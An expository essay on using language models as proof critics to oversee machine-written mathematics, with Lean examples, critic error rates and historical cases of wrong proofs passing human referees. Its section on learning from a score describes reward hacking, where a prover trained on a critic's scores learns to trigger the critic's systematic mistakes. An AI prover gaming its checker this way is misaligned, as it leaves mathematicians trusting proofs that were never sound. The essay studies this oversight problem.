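# Learned proof critics as oversight of superhuman mathematical reasoning

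## What is a learned proof critic, and why would anyone rely on one?

A learned proof critic is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to find errors in mathematical proofs. It reads a theorem and a proposed proof in ordinary mathematical prose and outputs a verdict, usually with a list of faults. Mathematicians run drafts through critics before posting them, and AI companies use critics to train provers, the models that write proofs.

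Learned proof critics matter because automated provers can write proofs faster than people can read them. As Braverman writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), machines can now assemble valid proofs at scale. By December 2026, these included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood since 1859. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) repeat an argument they first made in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, which requires human attention that is strictly limited. They were responding to OpenAI's release of 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026. They conclude that automated proving is a dead end, but one can accept their premise about attention without accepting that conclusion.

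A proof is "superhuman" if no available expert could have found it, or if no available expert can check it in reasonable time. A proof can meet one condition without meeting the other. A two-page argument may have escaped everyone for decades and still take only an afternoon to check, while a six-hundred-page argument may use only material from a graduate course and still exhaust every reader. Oversight suffers when a proof is hard to check, however it was found. Availability matters because some topics have only a handful of competent referees, who also have other work.

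### One theorem, written twice

The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning no fraction equals it. The usual proof opens *Number Theory*, a chapter of the textbook Mathematics in Lean. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so no whole number above 1 divides both a and b. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even. That makes a even, so a = 2c for some whole number c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is even as well. Then 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms.

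That is an informal proof. It moves from "a² is even" to "a is even" without justification, because any reader who has got this far can supply the reason (an odd number times itself is odd). Informal proofs contain many such gaps, and in a research paper only a specialist may be able to fill them.

A formal proof has no jumps. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago: a proof is a sequence of statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, some A and "A implies this". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form. Computers made the form practical. Here is the same theorem in Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians use most:

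```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sqrt_two : ¬ ∃ a b : ℕ, Nat.Coprime a b ∧ a ^ 2 = 2 * b ^ 2 := by
  rintro ⟨a, b, lowest, square⟩
  have a_sq : 2 ∣ a ^ 2 := ⟨b ^ 2, square⟩
  have a_even : 2 ∣ a := Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow a_sq
  have ⟨c, a_is⟩ := a_even
  have four : 2 * b ^ 2 = 4 * c ^ 2 := by rw [← square, a_is]; ring
  have b_sq : 2 ∣ b ^ 2 := ⟨c ^ 2, by linarith⟩
  have b_even : 2 ∣ b := Nat.prime_two.dvd_of_dvd_pow b_sq
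  exact Nat.not_coprime_of_dvd_of_dvd (by norm_num) a_even b_even lowest
```

The line beginning with `theorem` states the claim: there are no natural numbers a and b that share no common factor and satisfy a² = 2b². The sign ∣ means "divides". Each line that starts with `have` adds a fact, in the same order as the prose. Where the prose jumps from a² to a, the Lean proof cites `dvd_of_dvd_pow`, a theorem in Lean's shared library, Mathlib. By that theorem, a prime that divides a power of a number also divides the number. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite this way.

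Words such as `ring` and `linarith` call tactics, small programs that work out routine algebra. Every tactic produces a fully detailed piece of proof, which the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026) shows what happens when a very similar proof leaves out a step. Without the passage that proves the second number even, Lean stops at the last line, because that line uses a fact that has not been proved.

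The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended. The Lean manual distinguishes these two questions. The code above never mentions a square root or a fraction, and *Number Theory* notes that a theorem about √2 ought to say something about √2. The gap is harmless here, but in research mathematics, where one definition may rest on dozens of others, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the informal theorem. A good match between the two is called statement fidelity.

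### Referee, critic, proof assistant

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who concedes only when compelled. He takes this picture from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes. For most of the history of mathematics, the skeptic was a person. Today that person is typically a referee, an expert who reports to a journal on a manuscript's errors and unclear steps and on whether it deserves publication. Refereeing takes a lot of expert time. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI on unpublished research problems in which a pool of thirty experts graded just 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each.

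A learned critic works on the same prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one that takes in a problem, a proof and a marking scheme, then outputs a summary of the issues followed by a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. The critic needs no model solution to compare against, which matters because open problems have none. Checking takes computing time, and the DeepSeek team had enough to run 64 separate checks on a single proof.

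Working mathematicians use critics more casually. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically personally. The objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat agreement among the models as conclusive. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting. Gehrunger and colleagues also had one of OpenAI's models extract the main theorems of posted papers and look for counterexamples. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the next two months. Perhaps authors had begun to catch their mistakes with AI first. Gehrunger also allows that newer papers contain more machine-written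 argument, in which a model may have a harder time finding errors. The figures do not rule out this more worrying possibility.

A proof assistant checks a formal proof and either accepts it or returns an error message. Checking is fast even for very long proofs. The Riemann proof, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), has 17 million lines, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that an independent checker checked it in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Most of the work is in writing the formal proof. Hales puts the formalisation of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Autoformalisation, in which AI translates proofs into a formal language, has made this faster. In 2026 the AI company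 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its project had generated in 11 days.

The main reason to settle for a critic is that mathematicians still write in prose, and a critic can assess a paper as written. Formalising a proof is also a separate skill from finding one. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, which leaves the proof assistant with nothing to accept. A critic can also point to the flaw in a nearly correct proof and indicate how serious it is, which is useful to authors and for training provers. The case for critics weakens as autoformalisation improves.

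### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the prover writes several proofs of one theorem, a checker scores each, and the training program adjusts the prover to make the choices behind high-scoring proofs more likely and those behind low-scoring proofs less likely. A common recipe uses only relative scores, subtracting the group's average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two proofs out of eight score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every word in the two high-scoring proofs receives a push of +1.73 and every word in the other six a push of −0.58. *LeanPRM* (2026) applies much the same arithmetic, also with eight samples at a time, to train a critic instead of a prover. The procedure has no test of whether a proof is correct apart from the checker's score, so the prover learns whatever the checker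 scores highly.

The easiest way to check a calculation is to compare the prover's final answer with the known one. Shao and colleagues credit this method with raising models from poor to near-perfect results in answer-based competitions within a year. They also explain why it cannot teach models to write proofs. A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, and a model that earned full marks for it would learn to cancel sixes. Many theorems also have no answer to compare. "The square root of 2 is irrational" already states the conclusion, and the task is to prove it. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the vast majority of open problems are like this. Shao and colleagues add that models trained only on final answers often declare wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

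The score therefore has to come from something that examines the argument. Lean can do this for formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) scores both the whole proof and each tactic, counting everything from the first error onwards as wrong. For informal proofs, a critic can provide the score. It then serves as a reward model, meaning that its scores are used to train another model.

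### False accepts and false rejects

A checker makes a false accept when it passes a wrong proof and a false reject when it fails a correct one. Measuring how often either happens requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each proof is correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) got its ground truth from experts who checked 888 machine-written proofs of advanced mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, falsely rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs and falsely accepted 26.7% of the invalid ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was far more lenient, falsely rejecting 3.6% and falsely accepting 62.1%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are more useful as an illustration than as a guide to the best current performance.

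With such rates, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong depends on how many of the proofs being checked are correct. If 100 out of 1,000 proofs were correct, a critic with GPT-5.5's rates would accept about 79 correct proofs and 240 wrong ones, so three out of four accepted proofs would be wrong. If 900 were correct, it would accept about 710 correct proofs and 27 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of those accepted would be wrong.

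### Scoring, choosing, certifying

People use critics to score proofs in training, choose among candidate proofs, and certify results as true. The same error rate can do little harm in one of these uses and serious harm in another.

When Shao and colleagues trained their prover, they used the critic's score for each proof as the reward. Occasional random mistakes by the critic do limited damage because they tend to average out over thousands of proofs. A mistake that the critic makes every time is much worse, because training pushes the prover towards whatever triggers it. Raising the score without improving the proofs is called reward hacking.

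Choosing among proofs is an easier task for a critic, which only has to rank the better ones above the worse, though the top-ranked proof will still be wrong if every candidate is. On the hardest problems, the DeepSeek team started with 64 candidate proofs and ran 64 checks on each. The system kept the proofs with the highest average scores, rewrote them to address the reported issues, and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used a critic at Google DeepMind in a similar way, to narrow down attempts at 700 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős before human experts looked at them. The experts were still needed, since only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions marked correct or incorrect were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon*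 (2026).

People sometimes choose among candidate proofs themselves. Eleven mathematicians challenged AI with ten lemmas from their current research. For OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a prover worked back and forth with ChatGPT, which helped verify the proofs, and for some problems staff picked the best of a few attempts. Experts then judged about five of the ten correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

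Certifying means that people treat a theorem as true because the critic accepted its proof. No expert checks the proof afterwards, so any false accept stands, and later proofs may build on it. Kong and colleagues used their critic in nearly this way when they let it decide every score on their proof-writing test. As a precaution, they ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did, a rule called pessimistic verification. The worst a false accept could do there was misplace a model on a leaderboard. Shao and colleagues, who claimed a gold-medal score in olympiad mathematics, had mathematical experts assess the highest-scoring proofs, including those that had passed all 64 checks.

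## How do wrong proofs get past human referees?

Critics are usually measured against expert judgement, but experts pass wrong proofs too. By 1935 Maurice Lecat had identified 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, as Greiffenhagen (2024) notes in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*. Greiffenhagen, a sociologist, interviewed 87 editors of mathematical journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical referee reports. Most interviewees accepted that mistakes will get into print but still valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty".

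### What a referee checks

Most mathematical papers get one referee. Refereeing is so laborious that editors see a second report as wasted effort unless the result is especially important. Top journals first ask senior mathematicians for a quick opinion on a paper's importance, and send it to someone who checks the proofs only if that opinion is favourable. Greiffenhagen (2023) attributes this practice partly to the growing number of submissions. Younger mathematicians often do the checking because they still have the energy for it. Interviewees said it takes eight to ten hours on average, though one called fifty hours "not unusual".

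Referees seldom read a proof line by line. They work out the structure of the argument, find the few places where it needs a new idea, and study those. They may skip a step that uses a technique they know, since they could do it themselves, so an error in a routine-looking step has a good chance of surviving. According to Greiffenhagen, referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they find a passage they cannot follow and ask the author to fill the gap, and the author usually can.

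Editors disagree about how much checking to expect. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, wrote to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered the question about detail, six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail and five wanted some proofs checked. One of the six added that in practice checking some would do. Estimates of the hours needed ranged from 5 to 80. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among those of mid-level ones. These figures are the impressions of a few editors. Geist and colleagues did not give referees papers with known errors and count how many errors they caught, which is how one would test a learned critic.

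Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians about how they referee, and found that some check every detail while others trust certain authors. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically compared a result with what they already knew and checked it closely only if it looked surprising or suspicious. That is a sensible way to judge whether a theorem is true, but it works poorly for checking proofs, because a wrong proof of a believable theorem gets the least scrutiny.

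Referees usually know who the author is, which also affects how closely they check. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to a new PhD. Referees may still look harder when a well-known author moves into an unfamiliar field or when an author has a reputation for sloppiness. Editors also hold the author responsible for any mistake, which gives referees a reason to stop early. Yet some junior mathematicians hesitate to build on their own results until a journal has accepted them, and in those cases the author and referee are relying on each other to ensure that the proof is correct.

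Geist and colleagues describe mathematicians who use published theorems as black boxes, without reading the proofs. But *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) reports that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. A journal's single referee does not meet that standard. The reason for wanting several is that experts with different backgrounds check in different ways, so each additional one makes a substantial error less likely.

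### Disagreement over a short proof

Long papers are hard to check, but mathematicians can also disagree about a half-page proof. In 2013, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock published an experiment in which 109 research mathematicians judged an argument from undergraduate calculus that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant.

The argument starts from the rule that, for any k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k+1) plus a constant. Setting the constant to −1/(k+1) makes the integral (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k+1). As k approaches −1, that expression approaches ln x, and xᵏ approaches 1/x. The conclusion is that ln x is the integral of 1/x. This step is valid only if the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which the argument leaves unproved and which is true here but false in general.

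About a quarter of the 109 mathematicians accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers showed the objection to those who had accepted the proof, most of them stood by their verdict. The disagreement was more about whether an author may leave that step out than about a missed error. A journal might have used any one of these mathematicians as its only referee, so the decision could have depended on which one it chose.

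Some evidence suggests that referees agree more in mathematics than in other fields. Geist and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two referees agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 at one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science. The average over two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. But the referees were recommending whether to accept or reject papers, which depends on interest and novelty as well as correctness. Two referees will also agree if both skip the same faulty step.

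### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The proof was wrong, but it was accepted for eleven years.

Kempe argued by induction, assuming that four colours suffice for every smaller map. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a region, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. The hardest case has five neighbours that use all four colours, so one colour appears twice. In order around the region, these neighbours might be red, blue, red, green and yellow.

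Kempe's main tool was a chain, made up of a red region and every region reachable from it by passing only through red and yellow ones. Swapping red and yellow throughout this chain never gives two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kempe wanted to use such swaps to remove red from both red neighbours of the middle region, so that the middle region could be coloured red.

| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
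|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | red | blue | red | green | yellow |
| After Kempe's two swaps | green | blue | yellow | green | yellow |

If no blue–green chain connects neighbour 2 to neighbour 4, swapping blue and green in the chain from neighbour 2 turns neighbour 2 green and frees blue. A blue–yellow swap works the same way if no blue–yellow chain connects neighbour 2 to neighbour 5. If both chains exist, the blue–green chain and the middle region form a ring that separates neighbour 3 from neighbour 5. A red–yellow chain starting at neighbour 3 cannot cross this ring, so Kempe could turn neighbour 3 yellow without affecting neighbour 5. Similarly, the blue–yellow chain separates neighbour 1 from neighbour 4, so Kempe could turn neighbour 1 green.

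Either swap is safe alone, but doing both can fail because both rings contain blue regions and may cross at one. The first swap can then turn some yellow regions of the second ring red, so that ring no longer blocks the second swap. A region that has just changed from yellow to red may then be next to one that changes from green to red. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which this happens.

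A referee who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong. The conclusion was also easy to believe, since nobody had found a map that needed five colours. Peter Tait published another proof in 1880, and nobody pointed out its flaw until Julius Petersen did in 1891.

### A counterexample that did not settle the matter

Kempe's critic could show exactly where the proof failed. A century later, Carlos Simpson could not show where a paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky went wrong, and the error lasted much longer.

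Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 paper concerned homotopy theory, which studies spaces up to continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure that records a space's points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining paths and deformations hold as exact equations, rather than only up to a further deformation as in weaker ones. They claimed that strict ∞-groupoids could describe every space up to deformation, which would have been very useful because exact equations are much easier to work with.

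In 1998 Simpson showed that strict groupoids cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. The obstruction comes from a short calculation. Take a path that stays at one point, and two deformations, a and b, that begin and end with that path. One can combine them in sequence, written a∘b, or side by side, written a∗b. Write 1 for the deformation that does nothing. If the rules hold exactly, then

a∘b = (a∗1)∘(1∗b) = (a∘1)∗(1∘b) = a∗b = (1∘a)∗(b∘1) = (1∗b)∘(a∗1) = b∘a.

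In a strict groupoid, two deformations a and b can change places, and this is simply an equation. In a real space, changing places is itself a movement. On the sphere, two deformations can change places twice and return to where they started, yet the whole movement cannot be shrunk to nothing. A strict groupoid cannot represent that movement. Simpson suggested a possible repair in which the do-nothing deformation obeys its rules only up to further deformation.

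But he did not identify the faulty step in the 1991 proof. In a 2014 essay, Voevodsky recalled that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other it did not apply. He continued to believe the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 22 years after publication and 15 after the counterexample. Outsiders had two contradictory papers and no easy way to tell which was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians stopped using their result, but nobody pressed them about it.

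Around 2000, Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his own papers from the early 1990s was false. Study groups had worked through the paper for years without noticing the error. He replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was sufficient. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of his remaining career on proof assistants.

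### How common are errors?

Famous cases do not show how often published proofs are wrong. Philip Davis reported in 1972 that a former editor of Mathematical Reviews had told him, half in jest, that half of all printed mathematics papers were flawed. In a 2013 article in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, Joseph Grcar took a more systematic approach and studied the corrections that journals publish. A correction appears only if somebody finds the error, reports it and persuades a journal to print the notice. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that journals rarely print corrections and that many known mistakes are never recorded. A low correction rate may therefore mean few errors or little interest in recording them.

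Researchers can now use AI to look for errors directly. Gehrunger and colleagues did this in a counterexample search published in October 2026 for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They used GPT-6.1 Sol and had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. The chart in Proofs and Prompts gives the full breakdown.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
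|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier period, the model reported a counterexample to the literal wording in almost two thirds of papers, though most of these came from loose wording or errors with a simple repair. The papers are preprints, and many had not yet been refereed, so the rates are weak evidence of what referees miss. The search also covers only false statements. It would have missed the error in Kempe's paper, because the four-colour theorem he claimed to prove is true. The share of papers with a wrong proof could therefore be considerably higher than the share with a false theorem. And since the model is a learned system, it may miss counterexamples that a specialist would see.

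The fall in major errors is probably not just chance. At the earlier rate, 137 papers would contain about eight, and a sample of that size would contain two or fewer only about once in a hundred times. Gehrunger favours the explanation that authors check their papers with AI before posting. This fits the rest of the table, since an author who uses a model to look for counterexamples would remove small errors as well as large ones.

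But Gehrunger's other explanation, the rise of machine-written arguments, could produce the same pattern. Over a quarter of preprints in those two months acknowledged AI use. The source of an argument could matter even to a search aimed at the theorem, because a model looking for counterexamples may overlook the same special case as a similar model that helped to write the theorem. Comparing papers that acknowledge AI use with those that do not would help to separate the explanations, though authors do not always disclose their use.

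Such a search would have been much less informative a year or two earlier. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, contains 83 papers from ten scientific fields with errors that people had already identified. The best model found 21.1% of the errors. By December 2025, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues had built a checker on GPT-5 to count mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*).

### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

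The largest search so far translates papers into Lean. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions, written by its model Gemini 4, of theorems and proofs from tens of thousands of mathematics and computer science papers. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a Czech news item by miho, gives a count of 25,031 papers, about 90% of them from 2021 to 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports that an outside survey found 27,939.

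When Gemini could not prove its translation of a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check that instead. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that the project lists 1,109 papers with "refuted key results". That is about 4% of the collection on either count. According to miho, about another 75% have less serious remarks, such as differences in wording.

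Lean's approval makes these refutations look more certain than they are, because Gemini wrote the formal statements and may have misread the papers. It may have dropped an assumption that the author stated elsewhere or that every specialist would take for granted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* site warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals. The records that 新智元 describes are labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the latter meaning that nobody had yet asked the authors. The successful proofs can also be conditional. Radar Digital explains that where Lean's libraries lack a known theorem, the project may add it as an axiom, so the proof holds only if that theorem is true and the project has stated it correctly.

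Some of the objections are specific enough to test. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini gave a function that approaches zero without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected version. miho describes a more serious case, a study of ergodic theorems published in the Journal of Modern Dynamics in 2025. According to the study, certain averages approach 1, but in Gemini's example their real part stays at one half. Gemini repaired that claim by another method and left several other problems open. A paper from the refereed conference ICALP 2026 adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. Gemini objected that the new rule already follows from the old ones, which puts three claims in doubt, and offered no repair.

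Both of those papers had passed peer review, so if the objections hold up, they are examples of what referees miss. The 4% is hard to compare with MathArena's 6% because the two projects count different things. DeepMind counts the Bayesian paper among the refuted results, whereas MathArena would probably have classed it as an error with a simple repair.

### Wrong proofs and false theorems

A theorem can be true even when its proof is wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved Kempe's theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and their proof still used Kempe's chains. Heawood had already used the chains to show that five colours suffice. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, however, was false. In many other cases, the theorem is false as written but becomes true once the author adds a condition or corrects a constant.

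Castillo-Ramirez found more than one kind of mistake when he ran a few dozen published papers through AI. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed that all five were real. One was in his own 2023 paper, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

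Repair is common enough that some of it happens during translation into Lean. Scientific American reports that systems from the company Math, Inc. can detect and correct minor errors in papers. One of these systems turned a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean.

This helps explain how mathematics has managed with such light refereeing. If referees and readers are good at sensing which theorems are true, most of the wrong proofs they pass will have true conclusions, so people who use only the conclusions will usually come to no harm. But those who copy the method may carry the flaw into new work, where the conclusion might be false.

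Castillo-Ramirez points out that if someone reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm the error in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it did not flag.

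## What happens when a proof is too long or too unfamiliar to referee?

Journals can usually find someone to spend a few days on a paper, but some proofs would take a panel of referees years to check, and others rest on a theory that hardly anyone except the author has learned. The referees for the proof of the Kepler conjecture ran out of time. Fewer and fewer people knew the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Experts still disagree about whether one step in the claimed proof of the abc conjecture follows from the one before.

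### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a grocer's pile of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) outlines a later version of the argument, which follows the same general plan. Every ball has a radius of 1, so no two centres are closer than 2. The first step replaces the infinite arrangement with a question about the few balls near a central one. Each neighbour at a distance t between 2 and 2.52 counts for (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a ball that touches the central one counts for 1 and a ball at 2.52 counts for 0. The main task is to show that the total never exceeds 12, which is its value when twelve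 balls touch the central one. Any arrangement with a higher total would produce a network of a restricted kind. A computer lists all such networks and shows, one at a time, that no real arrangement of balls fits any of them. A computer also has to check nearly a thousand separate inequalities that the proof needs.

The Annals of Mathematics gave the paper to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it in the future either. In an account of the review that Hales and colleagues quote, Jeffrey Lagarias wrote that the referees had checked many specific assertions and found each one essentially correct. This left them with "a strong degree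 of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach". The Annals published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006.

Spot checks are weaker evidence than they sound, because a proof needs every step to be right. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and the referees check 300 of them, chosen at random, without finding a mistake. They can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are wrong, but that still allows nearly 100 wrong steps. Real referees do better than this by checking the steps that look most likely to fail. Even so, the panel's 99% reflected the referees' feeling about the theorem more than any measurement of errors in the text. Being 99% certain of each theorem would also be an uncomfortable standard for mathematics as a whole. If a result depended on fifty theorems, each with an independent 1% chance of being false,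 the chance that all fifty were true would be only about 60%.

In January 2003, before his proof was published, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. It ended in 2014 after the 20 work-years and 500,000 lines already mentioned. The formal theorem states that for every arrangement of balls there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² ball centres. Dividing this bound by r³ gives roughly the largest share of the sphere that the balls can fill. As r grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving Kepler's 74%. Checking the thousand inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

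During the project, Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error, which they repaired, was in the original proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. The referees were still right about the theorem, but the project did not certify the proof they had read. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the team substantially revised the written part with formalisation in mind. The final version also divides space differently, using a method that Christian Marchal introduced. Hales and colleagues therefore decline to say that the original is free of errors.

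The panel lacked time. The steps were understandable, and the author was there to explain them. A shortage of time is the easiest of these problems to solve with machines, because they can keep checking long after twelve people have given up.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the set of all turns that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem is the statement that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

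The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages, spread over several hundred articles by about a hundred authors, mostly from 1955 to 1983. Referees read the articles one by one, and no journal ever refereed the whole proof. The proof's overall plan is to suppose that some finite simple group is missing from the list, take the smallest such group, and show that it cannot exist. The authors divided the possible cases among themselves. If they left one out, a group missing from the list could fall under it, even if every published page were correct.

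The classification of finite simple groups was still missing one case when Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced its completion in the early 1980s. The missing case concerned "quasithin" groups, which are too small for the general methods to work on. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published the manuscript. Jean-Pierre Serre later recalled asking specialists about this. They told him that it was not a gap, only something that had not been written up, but Serre could not see the difference. People had been citing the theorem for some twenty years by the time Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a complete treatment of the quasithin case in 2004, which took about 1,200 pages in two volumes.

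The proof also omitted a case involving the sporadic group M22, because of an old mistake in calculating one of that group's properties. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with this case in 2008. Neither correction produced a new group.

Aschbacher made the best argument for trusting the theorem anyway in a 2005 article on very complex proofs. He was certain that the proof contained errors, but thought the chance that any particular one could not easily be fixed was practically zero, so he concluded that the theorem was almost certainly true. Many mathematicians think about long proofs this way, and the record mostly supports them. But small chances add up, so if a proof had a thousand errors and each had one chance in ten thousand of being fatal, the theorem would have about a 10% chance of failing. The quasithin case was also not easy to repair, though the repair succeeded.

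By the 1990s there was a different worry, that the few people who understood how the articles fitted together were getting old. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons had started to write a second, unified proof, but Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. By 2023 the series had reached its tenth volume and was still unfinished. In 2015 Stephen Ornes described in Scientific American how the remaining experts, several of them past retirement age, were racing to write everything down. The articles would survive in libraries, but the knowledge of which results replaced which, where the known mistakes were, and how a specialist would fill a step that the author had thought too obvious to print could disappear. Younger mathematicians had little reason to learn it, since the theorem was supposedly proved. The new volumes were the main safeguard until 2026, when the AI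 company Axiom announced the formal proof discussed in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c, but for 3 + 125 = 128 the only primes involved are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture, as stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), is that for any exponent above 1, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d raised to that exponent.

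In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof in four papers. It depended on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed largely alone. Ivan Fesenko, a number theorist who downloaded the papers at once, said in Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, "It was impossible to understand them." Specialists in the closest fields had the same trouble. O'Neil argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that the author is responsible for convincing them. On that view, Mochizuki did not yet have a proof, even if his argument was correct.

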